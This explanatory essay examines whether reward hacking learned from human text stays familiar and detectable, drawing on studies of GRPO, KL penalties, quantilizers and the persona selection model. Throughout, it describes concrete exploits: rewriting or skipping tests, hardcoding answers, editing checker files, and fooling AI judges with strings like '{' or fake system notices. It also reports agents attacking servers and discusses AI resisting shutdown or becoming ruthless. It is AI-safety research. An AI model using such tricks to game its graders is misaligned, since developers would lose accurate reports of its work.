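# Whether exploits inherited from human text are bounded, legible and easy to detect

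## What does it mean to say that inherited exploits are bounded and legible?

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure used for training or testing without doing what its designers meant it to capture, much as a student might by memorizing leaked exam answers. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, do this too. The human writing they learn from contains many examples of cheating, such as programmers' jokes about deleting a failing test, fraudsters' confessions, and advice on how to look busy. An inherited exploit is a way of cheating that a model can produce before any training on scores, because that writing describes or displays it.

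Some optimists see the inheritance as a safeguard. They expect cheating learned from human text to stay within strategies people know, so people should be able to foresee it, spot it in the model's reasoning, and close the loophole. Critics answer that well-known tricks do great harm when machines repeat them at scale, and may lead to ones nobody knows.

### How a grader's flaw becomes a habit

Developers first pre-train a language model, which means a neural network processes billions or trillions of examples and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections when it predicts badly. For text, the task is to predict what comes next in a document. Predicting the repair that follows a bug report requires some grasp of the code, and predicting a forum thread in which a tired programmer switches off the failing test requires some grasp of that behavior too. The *International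 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the product of this stage a base model and the refinement that follows post-training.

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training that matters most here. The model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The grader may be a test suite or other program, a person, or another language model. Developers also train many models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

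Suppose a developer wants a model to repair a function that calculates delivery charges. The grader runs twelve tests and awards 1 if the test program reports success and 0 if it doesn't. The model makes sixteen attempts. Two repair the function. One rewrites the tests so that they expect the wrong charges. One leaves the function broken but adds a table of right answers for the twelve test inputs. One makes the program quit before any test runs, with the status code that signals success. The other eleven fail. The algorithm receives five 1s and eleven 0s. Because the repairs and the tricks get the same score, it makes all five more likely.

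Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists these tricks among the known ways to hack a test suite and notes that training reinforces such behaviour "just as it would reinforce a real solution". Real repairs may displace the tricks on an easy task, but on a hard task where only one attempt in a thousand produces a real repair, the early exit could account for nearly all the reward.

Better tests narrow the gap between what a grader accepts and what people want, but they don't close it. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues from work on Alibaba's Qwen models that every grader is a stand-in for what people want. It classes reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that the tests accept.

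### Four claims that can fail separately

The hopeful view packs at least four claims together.

1. Training finds only exploits that the base model can already produce. "Can" needs care, because a language model ordinarily gives every possible string of text some probability above zero. The claim has content only if the exploit would turn up in a realistic number of attempts, as the early exit did among the sixteen.
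2. These exploits are of kinds that people recognize. A programmer who sees the early exit knows what it is for.
3. The model's written reasoning reveals them. Someone reading the chain of thought would find a plan to skip the tests, and not a paragraph about tidying the start-up code.
4. People can catch and patch them before serious harm. Somebody has to look, soon enough, and the repair to the grader has to hold.

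An inherited exploit isn't necessarily legible, and a legible one isn't necessarily easy to detect. Pre-training data contains machine logs, spam and garbled files as well as prose, so an exploit could come straight from the base model and still baffle a human reader. A model can also use an ordinary trick while its reasoning looks innocent. Even an open admission in the chain of thought doesn't help if nobody reads the log until a shop has charged customers the wrong amounts for a month. Conversely, training might find an exploit that the base model would almost never have tried but that any programmer could understand at a glance.

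A shortcut can look obvious in hindsight and still be much harder to anticipate. Someone can recognize it from a single finished case, but anticipating it means listing it before training starts, along with everything else a model might find. The Qwen Team removed later versions of the code from their training repositories, since those could contain the answer, and cut network access where tasks did not need it. They still warn that improving models may discover shortcuts "difficult to anticipate manually". They think no patch can permanently eliminate reward hacking while training keeps optimizing an imperfect measure.

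The claim about recognition also depends on how narrowly one categorizes the exploits. "Making the tests appear to pass" is a familiar category that covers every exploit in the delivery-charge example. With categories that broad, the claim can hardly be false, but it doesn't help a defender. "Quitting with a success code before the tests run" is narrow enough for a defender to block.

### The persona selection model

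The most explicit published basis for the hopeful view is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It proposes that pre-training teaches a network to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas, drawn from real people, fiction and stories about robots. To predict novels and forum arguments well, a network has to track what the people in them want and believe. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, also titled *The persona selection model*, these refinements take place roughly "within the space of existing personas".

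Marks and colleagues therefore expect dangerous behaviours and their causes "to look familiar to humans", arising from traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Their claim is mainly about character and motive. A coding model with a devious persona would cheat for reasons people understand, but the theory does not list the ways it might cheat.

Much of the evidence concerns how training in one narrow area affects behaviour in others. If each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would act that way, the Assistant should also pick up that character's other traits. Marks and colleagues collect several experiments in which this happens. A model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might. Another, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German,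 replied in German when told to be Pangolin, though it had seen no demonstrations of German replies. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more broadly, but the effect goes away if the training prompts ask for insecure code. This last result seems the most telling, because the code is the same in both cases but the request changes what sort of person would write it.

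Models also behave like characters in ways no one intended to reward. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, the stock example from stories of AI takeover.

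Studies of the networks' internals also support the theory. Wang and colleagues (2025), whom Marks and colleagues cite, found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Lu and colleagues found that an internal direction marking a model as an assistant already exists in the base model. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret with current tools than patterns that post-training creates, which would bias the evidence in the theory's favour.

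Other behaviour fits the theory badly. Models with advanced mathematical skills have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to limits and bugs in the network that plays the character, much as an author who does not know the boiling point of water cannot write a character who does. That is plausible, but the theory then predicts that a model's intentions will be human-like without predicting how the model will carry them out, and an exploit is a way of carrying out an intention. The theory also becomes harder to refute, because much strange behaviour can be attributed to bugs.

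### What its authors doubt

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like a computer's operating system. It runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. On the "router" view, which lies in between, a simple learned mechanism chooses among characters.

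One of their experiments shows how hard it is to decide between the shoggoth view and the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which a human user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one it would rather avoid, and had it continue the user's words. It wrote "heads", the preferred outcome, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants, the base model typically stayed near even odds, so post-training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. That change could reflect preferences in the network itself, which would fit the shoggoth view, or the Assistant's traits carrying over to other characters, which would fit the operating-system view.

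Their other doubt concerns scale. Networks trained only by reinforcement learning, without human examples, have reached superhuman play at chess and Go, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a persona. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might be different. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that are already there, and reusing an existing character is probably easier for the learning algorithm than building a new source of goals. The evidence they cite on the first reason is mixed: models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows. Their impression, which they had not tested by measurement, was that the theory's predictions had not become less accurate during 2025,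 when post-training scaled up substantially.

The theory gives only limited assurance that reasoning will be legible. The chain of thought should stay readable if the network models it as the Assistant's own thinking, but the theory doesn't imply this if the chain of thought works more like scratch computation.

Later work has not settled the matter. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, say it is unclear whether trained character survives further reinforcement learning, and list results on both sides. They taught a model principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but it still learned to hack coding tests once reinforcement learning rewarded that. A forum essay, *RL creates split personas*, proposes a refinement, which is that heavy reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn reward in each context. This would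 explain why a model can cheat egregiously on some tasks and seem well behaved on others. The essay calls the idea far from proven.

### Harm at scale, and progression to the unfamiliar

The reply about scale does not depend on the tricks being new, because recognizing a familiar one, such as breaking into a server, does not undo the damage. Gui makes a version of this argument. The models in that investigation searched the computer they were running on for leaked answers, using commands that any engineer would know, inside a sealed test environment. Gui notes that on a developer's own machine, the same commands would reach private files, other projects and passwords. Khursheed and colleagues point to incidents outside the laboratory, in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though their reasoning described the attack as out of scope.

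*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a reply to Marks and colleagues, argues that a model's persona will not stay familiar as the model progresses. It accepts their theory as roughly true of present models. But pre-training text contains no real superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) for a persona to draw on. If reinforcement learning pushes a model that far, the model must extrapolate beyond any character in that text, by a process quite unlike the way people grow up. One reader objected that the persona need not break down at that point, because the motives and quirks that earlier training strengthened would mostly persist. The two sides disagree about whether the model would still have the same character after that much extrapolation.

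Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the clearest theoretical version of the progression reply. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) starts from the observation that impressive feats don't happen by chance, so something must explain how an AI finds the actions that achieve them. He thinks the only two explanations that work in practice are imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled human would do and does it, and consequentialism, where it searches for whatever actions bring about a desired result. Imitation carries over human restraint along with human skill, but search doesn't, and under search a rule like "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". A pure imitator would delete a failing test about as often as programmers do in similar circumstances, while a pure consequentialist would delete it whenever that raised the score,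 and would move on to any other method that raised it more.

Byrnes thinks current language models work mostly by imitation. His earlier *Foom & Doom 2* illustrates this with numbers he admits he invented for the probability that a model produces a hard proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained network, 0.1% for a base model, and 30% for a model after all its reinforcement learning. With these numbers, pre-training doubles the probability about 156 times, and all later training doubles it about 8 times. In this picture, post-training makes some inherited patterns more likely than others and adds little that is new.

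Byrnes does not expect this picture to last. He argues that training on human approval removes incoherent and grumpy behaviour but cannot separate lasting niceness from niceness that ends when betrayal becomes advantageous, since the two look alike. Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks then selects for success by any means, including lying and cheating. He expects ruthlessness by default whether developers rebuild language models around search or the models keep drawing mainly on imitation, in which case he expects a different kind of AI to overtake them. A commenter on the 2026 essay objected that a planner that grows out of a human imitator might keep human-like goals.

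### How human-like must safe motives be?

In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how bad it would be if AIs' motives did turn out strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in that book that present methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, and that powerful AIs acting on them would be catastrophic. Carlsmith finds strange motives quite plausible but disputes that catastrophe follows from them. He agrees that slightly wrong values lead to disaster if an AI optimizes the whole future for them, but says developers can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects options for "rogue" behaviour such as resisting shutdown.

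He argues that rejecting an option is more like classifying pictures of cats than like generating the most cat-like picture possible. Image classifiers work in partly inhuman ways, and doctored pictures that wouldn't fool a person do fool them, but they can still be reliable enough for practical use. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in certain cases. That difference makes the AI dangerous only if it arises in the risky situations the AI actually meets. By the same reasoning, it would be enough for a coding model to avoid tampering with the tests for a reason no programmer would give, as long as that reason held on the tasks people used it for.

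Carlsmith also thinks that misbehaviour so far has mostly served goals people can understand, such as finishing the task or being helpful, though he says this could change fast. He concedes that strange motives make it harder to predict what a model will do in a new situation, and that a model pursuing a long-term goal may get around a prohibition, for example by misleading people without technically lying. He hopes that intermediate systems with somewhat alien motives can be safe enough to help with the research that later systems will need, but he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such motives to restrain AIs smarter than people.

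## Can training find an exploit that the base model would almost never try?

The early exit in the delivery-charge example turned up once in sixteen attempts, so training could reward it. Many possible exploits are far rarer. With few exceptions, reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model actually produces, which is a reason to hope that training won't find them. How many exploits this rules out depends on how many attempts a developer runs.

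### How one answer gets reinforced

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. "Policy" here means the model, seen as a set of probabilities over what to write next. One training step works as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The grader scores each answer.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. The result is the answer's advantage.
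4. The algorithm adjusts the network so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

The changed model then writes fresh answers, and the cycle repeats. In the standard version, which *Part I* (2025) sets out, the third step is:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the scores in the group vary. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard repair. Seven honest attempts fail and score 0, and one quits before the tests run and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the early exit gets an advantage of about 2.5 and each honest failure gets about −0.35. If the repair is easy and six of the seven honest attempts succeed, the early exit still scores 1, but its advantage falls to 0.35, a seventh of what it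 was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages when nearly all the answers in a group are wrong or nearly all are right.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. An exploit that the model did not try in any group never enters the calculation. The hopeful view's first claim rests on this mechanism.

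The argument has one gap. The same network handles every problem, so a trick reinforced on one problem can become more likely on others. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on millions of puzzle games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and the player needs a hammer. In one run, the model never tried the second tool on one of nine obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other obstacles to switch after the usual tool failed. An exploit therefore has to succeed somewhere in training, but not necessarily on the task where it later does damage.

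### Predicting which loophole comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran the most direct test of how sampling limits exploits, in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They used language models as judges, which compare an answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer. Some such judges accept a lone "{" as correct, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Lyu and colleagues took 14 of these patterns from earlier work, including random characters, the single word "True", fake system notices and bare assertions that the answer is correct. For each of seven judges, they then measured each pattern's false-positive rate, which is the share of 471 problems on which the judge accepted a typical string of that kind.

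A string that the judge always accepts does no harm if the model never writes it, and a string that the model writes constantly earns nothing if the judge always rejects it. So they multiplied the two:

exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity here is how often the model produces the pattern before reinforcement learning begins. Each training step in the experiments used 256 answers (eight for each of 32 problems), so the expected number of accepted exploits per step at the start is 256 times the exposure.

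Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model they trained, naturally produced very few exploit-like answers. They sampled eight answers to each of 21,845 problems, and only 19 of the 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 patterns. At 256 answers a step, that rate gives 0.028 exploit-like answers per step, or about eight over a 300-step run, assuming the judge accepts every one. None of the runs that started from this natural rate led to exploitation within 300 steps. In one of them, the model wrote five such answers out of 76,800.

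Lyu and colleagues had to plant exploits in the model to study exploitation. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with exploit strings, so that each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model, so every pattern was rare in one version and common in another. The judges' false-positive rates stayed the same across versions, which let the researchers separate the effect of the model's propensity to exploit from the effect of the judge.

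They ran 36 main experiments, 33 with planted patterns and three without. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of answers that fitted it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs. In five of the 12, it ranked highest on the product of the two factors but on neither factor alone.

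The researchers recorded predictions before training and tested them in ten further runs. In four runs, they blocked one pattern by rule. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, at 3% to 3.8% of the examples, chosen so that exposure predicted one pattern and one of the single factors predicted the other.

| Runs with exploitation | First exploit had highest exposure | Highest false-positive rate | Highest propensity |
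|---|---|---|---|
| 12 main runs | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 runs with one pattern blocked | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 runs with two planted patterns | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Testing a judge's general accuracy is not enough, because a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. A judge called R1-Distill-Verifier graded ordinary answers more accurately than the model it was built from (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. In runs on hard problems, the trained models exploited R1-Distill-Verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one of three.

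Exposure has less of an advantage over the false-positive rate alone if the aim is only to list which patterns are at risk. In pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate. The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not fully independent.

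### Hard problems, blocked patterns and takeovers

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, meaning those the original model had solved once or twice in eight tries. The two runs in each of twelve pairs differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge on hard problems but not easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even patterns with more than nine expected accepted exploits per step did not become more frequent.

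A likely reason is that GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 in a typical hard group and 0.7 to 0.8 in an easy one. Difficulty may not fully explain the difference, since the hard and easy problems also came from different sources in different proportions. But Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found something similar in coding tasks, where putting easy problems first led to cheating sooner than many other orderings did. They suggest that this ordering concentrates the hard problems late in training, where correct solutions are scarce and compete weakly with the exploits.

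Four runs each blocked one pattern to imitate what happens when a developer patches a loophole and trains again. In two of them, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the model still exploited the same pattern first as it had without the block. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had originally exploited first. The pattern with the next-highest exposure took its place in one run, as predicted. In the other, the predicted pattern was a fake system notice, but the model exploited a different one first. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time and all answers 26% of the time, so the notice barely beat the group average and earned almost no advantage. Blocking the original pattern delayed the first exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

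In six runs, a second pattern later became common too, and the judge always accepted it more often than the first. In two of these runs, the patterns were "{", which the judge accepted on 69% of problems, and "Thought process:", which it accepted on 86%. At first most answers were ordinary attempts and the judge accepted about a fifth of them, so both patterns scored well above the average. The model wrote "{" about four times as often, so "{" was rewarded more often and spread first. But as "{" filled the groups, the average rose toward 69%, and answers with "{" no longer scored much above it. "Thought process:" still did, and by step 300 it had replaced "{" in both runs. A second pattern can take over only while the model still writes it occasionally. In one run the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first one remained the most common.

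An audit of exposure therefore predicts the first loophole much better than it predicts where a run ends up. In the runs with two planted patterns, the patterns that took over started at 0.89 to 1.46 expected accepted exploits per step. No pattern in the main runs took off from below 1.92, so a developer who used 1.92 as a safety threshold would have cleared every pattern that took over in the two-pattern runs.

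### What changes with far more samples

Three hundred steps is a short run. Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 280 divided by the expected number of accepted exploits per step. If that held for the natural rate of 0.028, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps, or roughly 2.6 million answers. This extrapolation goes far beyond their data and makes the generous assumption that all 14 patterns act as a single exploit that the judge always accepts. Still, a large developer could manage a run of that size. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The first stage ran for 3,600 steps, with 16 answers per question and batches of 256 to 512. If those batches count questions, that stage took at least 14 million answers.

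Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested the effect of the training budget. Their key-and-hammer models had first learned from a written record of games, and the researchers controlled how often that record showed the right switch. When it appeared in one of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it with the original budget. Training even made the switch rarer, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually worked. With four to eight times the budget, however, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level learned the switch. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimate that half the runs would learn it with about 40 times the original budget.

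The number of groups expected to contain at least one winning switch predicted success, and about 35 such groups gave even odds. Extra winners within a group added little, so for a fixed total of attempts, many small groups worked better than a few large ones. The number 35 comes from a toy world and models of at most 85 million parameters, and it shifted when the training settings changed. The number for a large coding model may well be quite different, but it should still be true that when training never finds an exploit, the reason may only be that it stopped too early.

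A low initial rate of cheating is weak reassurance, because starting rate and budget don't fully determine when cheating becomes common. Deng and colleagues recorded more than 19 million answers from 325 coding runs with two deliberate loopholes. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the answers cheated. Some models that cheated more often before training took longer to reach onset than models that had rarely cheated. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of answers per problem and chance all affected the onset. In one of the two settings, models rarely hardcoded the expected outputs at first, but hardcoding eventually dominated. These results don't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run and did not try to predict onset across different training recipes.

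How soon training finds an exploit also depends on what tends to accompany it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. Models found a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training rewarded the two together. In two of eight settings, no hacking appeared. The researchers attributed this to the behavior's rarity and thought that hacking might appear with many more training steps.

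### Bounded by sampling, but not always recognizable

The study of the 14 patterns supports the claim that sampling limits what training can exploit, at least early on. But it used one small model, integer-answer mathematics and exploits the researchers had planted, and its detectors covered only patterns already on the list. Lyu and colleagues note that larger models may find other patterns.

It gives much less support to the claim that people will recognize what training finds. A few of the 14 patterns are recognizably human cheating. A student might well write "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" and hope that nobody checks. Anyone can see that a lone "{" isn't an answer, but an examiner who knew how people cheat would have no reason to expect it, and couldn't tell from the string why a judge accepts it. This weakness isn't limited to small judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,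 the largest of the seven, accepted "{" on about 85% of problems and almost none of the other patterns.

Tang and colleagues saw both kinds of behavior in one project. Their trillion-parameter model wrote things like "I'll wing it and go with 2", which they trace to internet forums in its training data. In a test on a smaller model, a loose formatting rule allowed more text after a finished answer, and the model learned to append endless garbled text.

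*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary cheating. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could cheat by editing the file that stated the problem or the file that checked the answer. Of eight publicly available models, only two learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other models on solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of these models reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

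The examples influenced how the models cheated as well as how often. One model that had seen them disabled the check, while one that had learned without them changed the target to a number it could reach. Any programmer would understand both tricks. But the first model had learned its trick from another AI's output, after the developers' filter kept every solution that passed the tests. A base model's tendency to cheat is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do if developers add cheating examples, even by accident, between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

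### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Researchers have also argued over whether training can produce legitimate skills that the base model almost never shows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when k was 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more reliable at reaching solutions the base model could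 already produce, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

If that is right, reinforcement learning should mostly amplify exploits that the base model can already produce in a few hundred tries. Some later results support this. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO lost 6.3% of problems that the base model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. That is a small net loss in skill, but the 5.4% matters more for exploits, because a newly learned way to cheat is a problem even if the model has forgotten another.

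*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) disputes the measurements. It points out that base models tend to ramble, so a limit on answer length cuts them off more often, which can create or hide a crossing between the two curves. Only one of nine public models narrowly met its standard for a real crossing, and none did after a correction for multiple comparisons. This weakens the evidence that base models overtake trained ones, though it doesn't show that training adds new abilities.

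*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides positive evidence. It reports that a model trained to simplify logic circuits found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The trained model apparently built these solutions from steps it already partly knew. Tang and colleagues found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, which suggests a period of discovery followed by one of sharpening. They also call pre-training a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach, but their measurements support only the weaker claim that there is a plateau within one training process.

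Part of the disagreement is over how many attempts the base model should get before an ability counts as new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge if the base model finishes eight attempts and gets all of them wrong. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a standard of what a model could solve with unlimited attempts. Taken literally, that standard makes new abilities almost impossible, since hardly any string has zero probability. For exploits, the useful limit is the number of attempts that a real training run makes, which lies between these two.

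Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at where in an answer a trained model differs from its base model. They had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but wherever its first choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. This affected about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model with substituted tokens solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model alone, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance.

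Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not prove that training creates lines of reasoning the base model lacks. The base model would not have ranked the borrowed tokens first, but it might still have chosen some of them occasionally. But the result shows how a few choices can redirect a whole answer, and an exploit could arise the same way. If an exploit depended on three unusual choices, each with a 5% chance, the model would produce it about once in 8,000 answers, close to the rate at which Lyu's untouched model wrote its 19 strange strings. If training raised each chance to 50%, the exploit would appear in one answer in eight.

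## Does staying close to a model of human text keep behaviour human-like?

Developers can limit how far training moves a model after it has found an exploit. They usually do this by penalising KL divergence, a measure of how much one policy's probabilities differ from another's. The starting model learned to imitate human text, so one might expect a policy that stays close to it to keep acting much as people do, and part of this can be proved.

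### What the penalty guarantees

Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base model produces an output y, and π(y) for the probability that the trained model does. (In practice the comparison is often with a model that has already had some fine-tuning.) The divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = sum over all y of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

This measure averages, over the outputs the trained model writes, the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. The result is very large if the trained model keeps doing something to which the base model gave almost no probability, but stays small if the trained model only stops doing something the base model often did.

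Training with the penalty aims for the highest value of

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β is the price of one nat. If the reward r(y) lies between 0 and 1, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective can be written as β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*), where only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) uses a solution of the same form to improve policies that start from demonstrations.

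Z is at least 1 because no reward is negative, and exp(r(y)/β) is at most exp(1/β) because no reward exceeds 1. Therefore no output becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model.

Suppose the base model makes the test program quit early once in a million attempts, and this trick scores 1 while everything else scores 0. At β = 0.1, the trick's odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, which brings it to about 2% of outputs. At β = 0.05, its odds grow by a factor of about 485 million, which brings it to 99.8%.

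If the base model also repairs the code properly one time in ten, the trick appears in only about one output in 100,000 at β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the probabilities of repairs and tricks by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as in the base model. This holds only for the ideal solution, whereas actual training moves toward higher scores in small steps. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that without a penalty, the share of hacks among accepted answers can grow during training, because an update that makes right answers more likely can increase the probability of hacks by a larger factor.

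A model that always uses a trick diverges least from the base model if it keeps only the outputs that contain the trick, in their original proportions. If the trick had probability p, each of those outputs becomes 1/p times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/p). For the one-in-a-million trick, that is 13.8 nats, and at β = 0.1 the penalty of 1.38 exceeds the largest possible reward. For a trick that the base model already uses once in a hundred attempts, the divergence is 4.6 nats and the penalty is 0.46, which a reward of 1 easily outweighs.

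So the penalty depends on how rare an output is, not how harmful it is. It may not stop a model from threatening or bribing the people who rate its answers, because human text contains plenty of threats and bribes, and a base model won't give them near-zero probability. Moya and colleagues point out more generally that a penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The penalty depends on the policy, the reference model and the grader, none of which shows which accepted answers are right. In one of their examples, the grader accepts both a right answer and a wrong one, and the current policy already favours the right answer more than the reference model did. The penalty then pulls the policy back toward the reference model and increases errors.

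The guarantee also weakens whenever developers update the reference. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) study a method that periodically replaces the reference with the current model. They show that i rounds with a penalty of β give the same ideal policy as one round with a penalty of β/i. Two rounds at 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one round at 0.05, which is enough to raise the early exit's share of outputs from 2% to nearly 100%.

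### Quantilizers and the need for a trusted distribution

*New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes a different design with a similar guarantee, the quantilizer, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

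A quantilizer discards every action outside the top fraction q, which makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely. Any damage that the utility function leaves out can therefore rise, on average, by at most the same factor. If a person's decisions do two dollars of unnoticed damage on average, a 0.1-quantilizer's do at most twenty dollars, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most two hundred. This limit holds even if nobody knows what the damage is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with an equally low limit on damage gets more utility. The ideal policy under a KL penalty has the same kind of limit, with exp(1/β) in place of 1/q, so a penalty of 0.1 protects about as well as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/22,000 of actions.

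All this assumes that the trusted distribution deserves trust. *When to use quantilization* expresses this assumption as a limit on the hidden loss in the demonstrations. Teachers may leave some failures out of the reward they write down, but they must not commit those failures often themselves. If the average hidden loss in the demonstrations is k, the quantilizer's average is at most k/q. The essay also shows that every quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 loses this guarantee if actions can have huge unseen benefits as well as huge unseen harms. The average in the demonstrations may have looked acceptable only because rare benefits offset common harms, and selecting for the stated utility may discard those benefits. In that case, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

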